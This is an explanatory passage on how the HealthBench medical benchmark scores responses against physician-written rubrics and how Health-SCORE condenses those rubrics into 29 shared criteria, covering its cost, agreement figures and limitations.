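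Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never 0. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, a judge decides for each one whether the response meets it. The score for a conversation is

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

If the positive criteria add up to 20 points, and a response earns 15 of them but also meets a criterion worth −8, it scores 7/20, or 0.35. A response can score below 0 if its penalties exceed the points it earns. The benchmark's overall result is the average of the conversation scores, so conversations with longer checklists don't count for more.

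HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which cover critical behaviour such as referring someone to emergency care. Several physicians validated each criterion, and the criteria appear in 3,671 of the conversations. A consensus criterion resembles an item from a corpus-wide list but applies only where relevant. Because it recurs, researchers can calculate how often a model fails it, which isn't possible for a criterion about one patient's medication.

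The physicians' other criteria also allow some statistics, because each belongs to one of five categories, such as accuracy or completeness. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues used the categories in *Health-SCORE* to break down GPT-5's results on health data tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-5 scored 0.74 on following instructions but only 0.23 on context awareness, a weakness that an overall average would not show.

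HealthBench is better protected against bad items than most benchmarks because physicians wrote its checklists. Its judge, GPT-4.1, was also tested on an unusually large set of 60,896 examples. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues report that in five of the seven themes, it agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did. But the physicians' work took 11 months, and someone has to write a new checklist for each new conversation.

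### Health-SCORE: reusing what physicians wrote

Health-SCORE is designed to avoid that cost. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues noticed that many of HealthBench's criteria apply the same principle to different cases. For example, one criterion may forbid inventing laboratory results and another may require a patient's details to be accurate, but both check that the response is faithful to the available information.

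The 29 shared criteria condense about 5,000 original criteria, an average of roughly 170 each, from 477 conversations on health data tasks, the theme on which leading models did worst. Software grouped the originals by their embeddings, then experts corrected the groups and removed outliers. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments, with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.9. The experts' work took several weeks.

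For each new question, a model rates the relevance of every shared criterion from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a fixed threshold. Its choices matched the physicians' criteria 83% of the time, and this rate varied little between models and prompts. The table shows the average size of the different lists.

| List | Items | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4.1 for each question | 7.8 | 243 |
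| Written by physicians for each conversation | 10.5 | 453 |
| Health-SCORE, all criteria | 29 | 1,117 |
| Health-SCORE, relevant criteria only | 11.5 | 431 |

Selection makes the shared list about as short as the physicians' lists. It saves money only if several responses share the same selection, because selecting requires rating all 29 criteria, which takes 29 calls. If the judge also needs one call per criterion, a single response takes about 40 calls with selection and 29 without. For two responses that share a selection, the totals are 52 and 58.

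The shared criteria work well for faults that a judge can recognize from the conversation. In one example, a user asks for a short account of a child's ear infection to be rewritten as a structured medical note. Qwen3-32B added examination findings that the user hadn't mentioned and scored −0.25 on the physicians' criteria. After training with Health-SCORE, it kept to the user's information and scored 0.82. One shared criterion forbids inventing clinical information, so no one had to write a criterion specific to ear infections.

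That approach works less well for specialist knowledge. The physicians' list for the woman in labour gives credit for advising her to use massage and cold packs if she bleeds heavily after the birth. A shared criterion can only require treatment that follows current guidelines, so the judge must know what they recommend, as it had to know the answer in the Everest example.

The results for GPT-5 fit this pattern. When the researchers put the selected criteria in its prompt, its score for context awareness rose from 0.23 to 0.50, but its score for completeness rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. A general reminder can prompt a model to ask for missing information, but it doesn't specify which facts an answer needs. The scores were almost the same with o3 as the judge.

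The 29 criteria also show that condensing a large collection can still leave overlapping, compound or overly specific criteria. Two concern missed signs of a life-threatening condition, and two others require following the latest clinical guidelines. One combines factual accuracy, completeness and safety. Another requires that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which is wrong for most patients, so selection is necessary. During training, all the selected criteria counted equally, so repeats implicitly gave their subjects extra weight.

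Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues don't report how closely Health-SCORE's scores for a response match those from a physician's list. Its success in training makes it promising for evaluation, but anyone using it to grade answers would first have to test that agreement.

A simpler combination is to keep a small shared list and add a specific one for each request. The bridge summary passes seven of the ten items in the two lists together, which gives 0.70. But when the specific lists vary in length, pooling the items changes how much each list counts. Five shared items make up 63% of the score when there are three specific ones, but only 29% when there are twelve. Calculating a separate pass rate for each list avoids this and keeps the shared score comparable across articles. It also shows that the bridge summary has one fault in its writing and two in its content.
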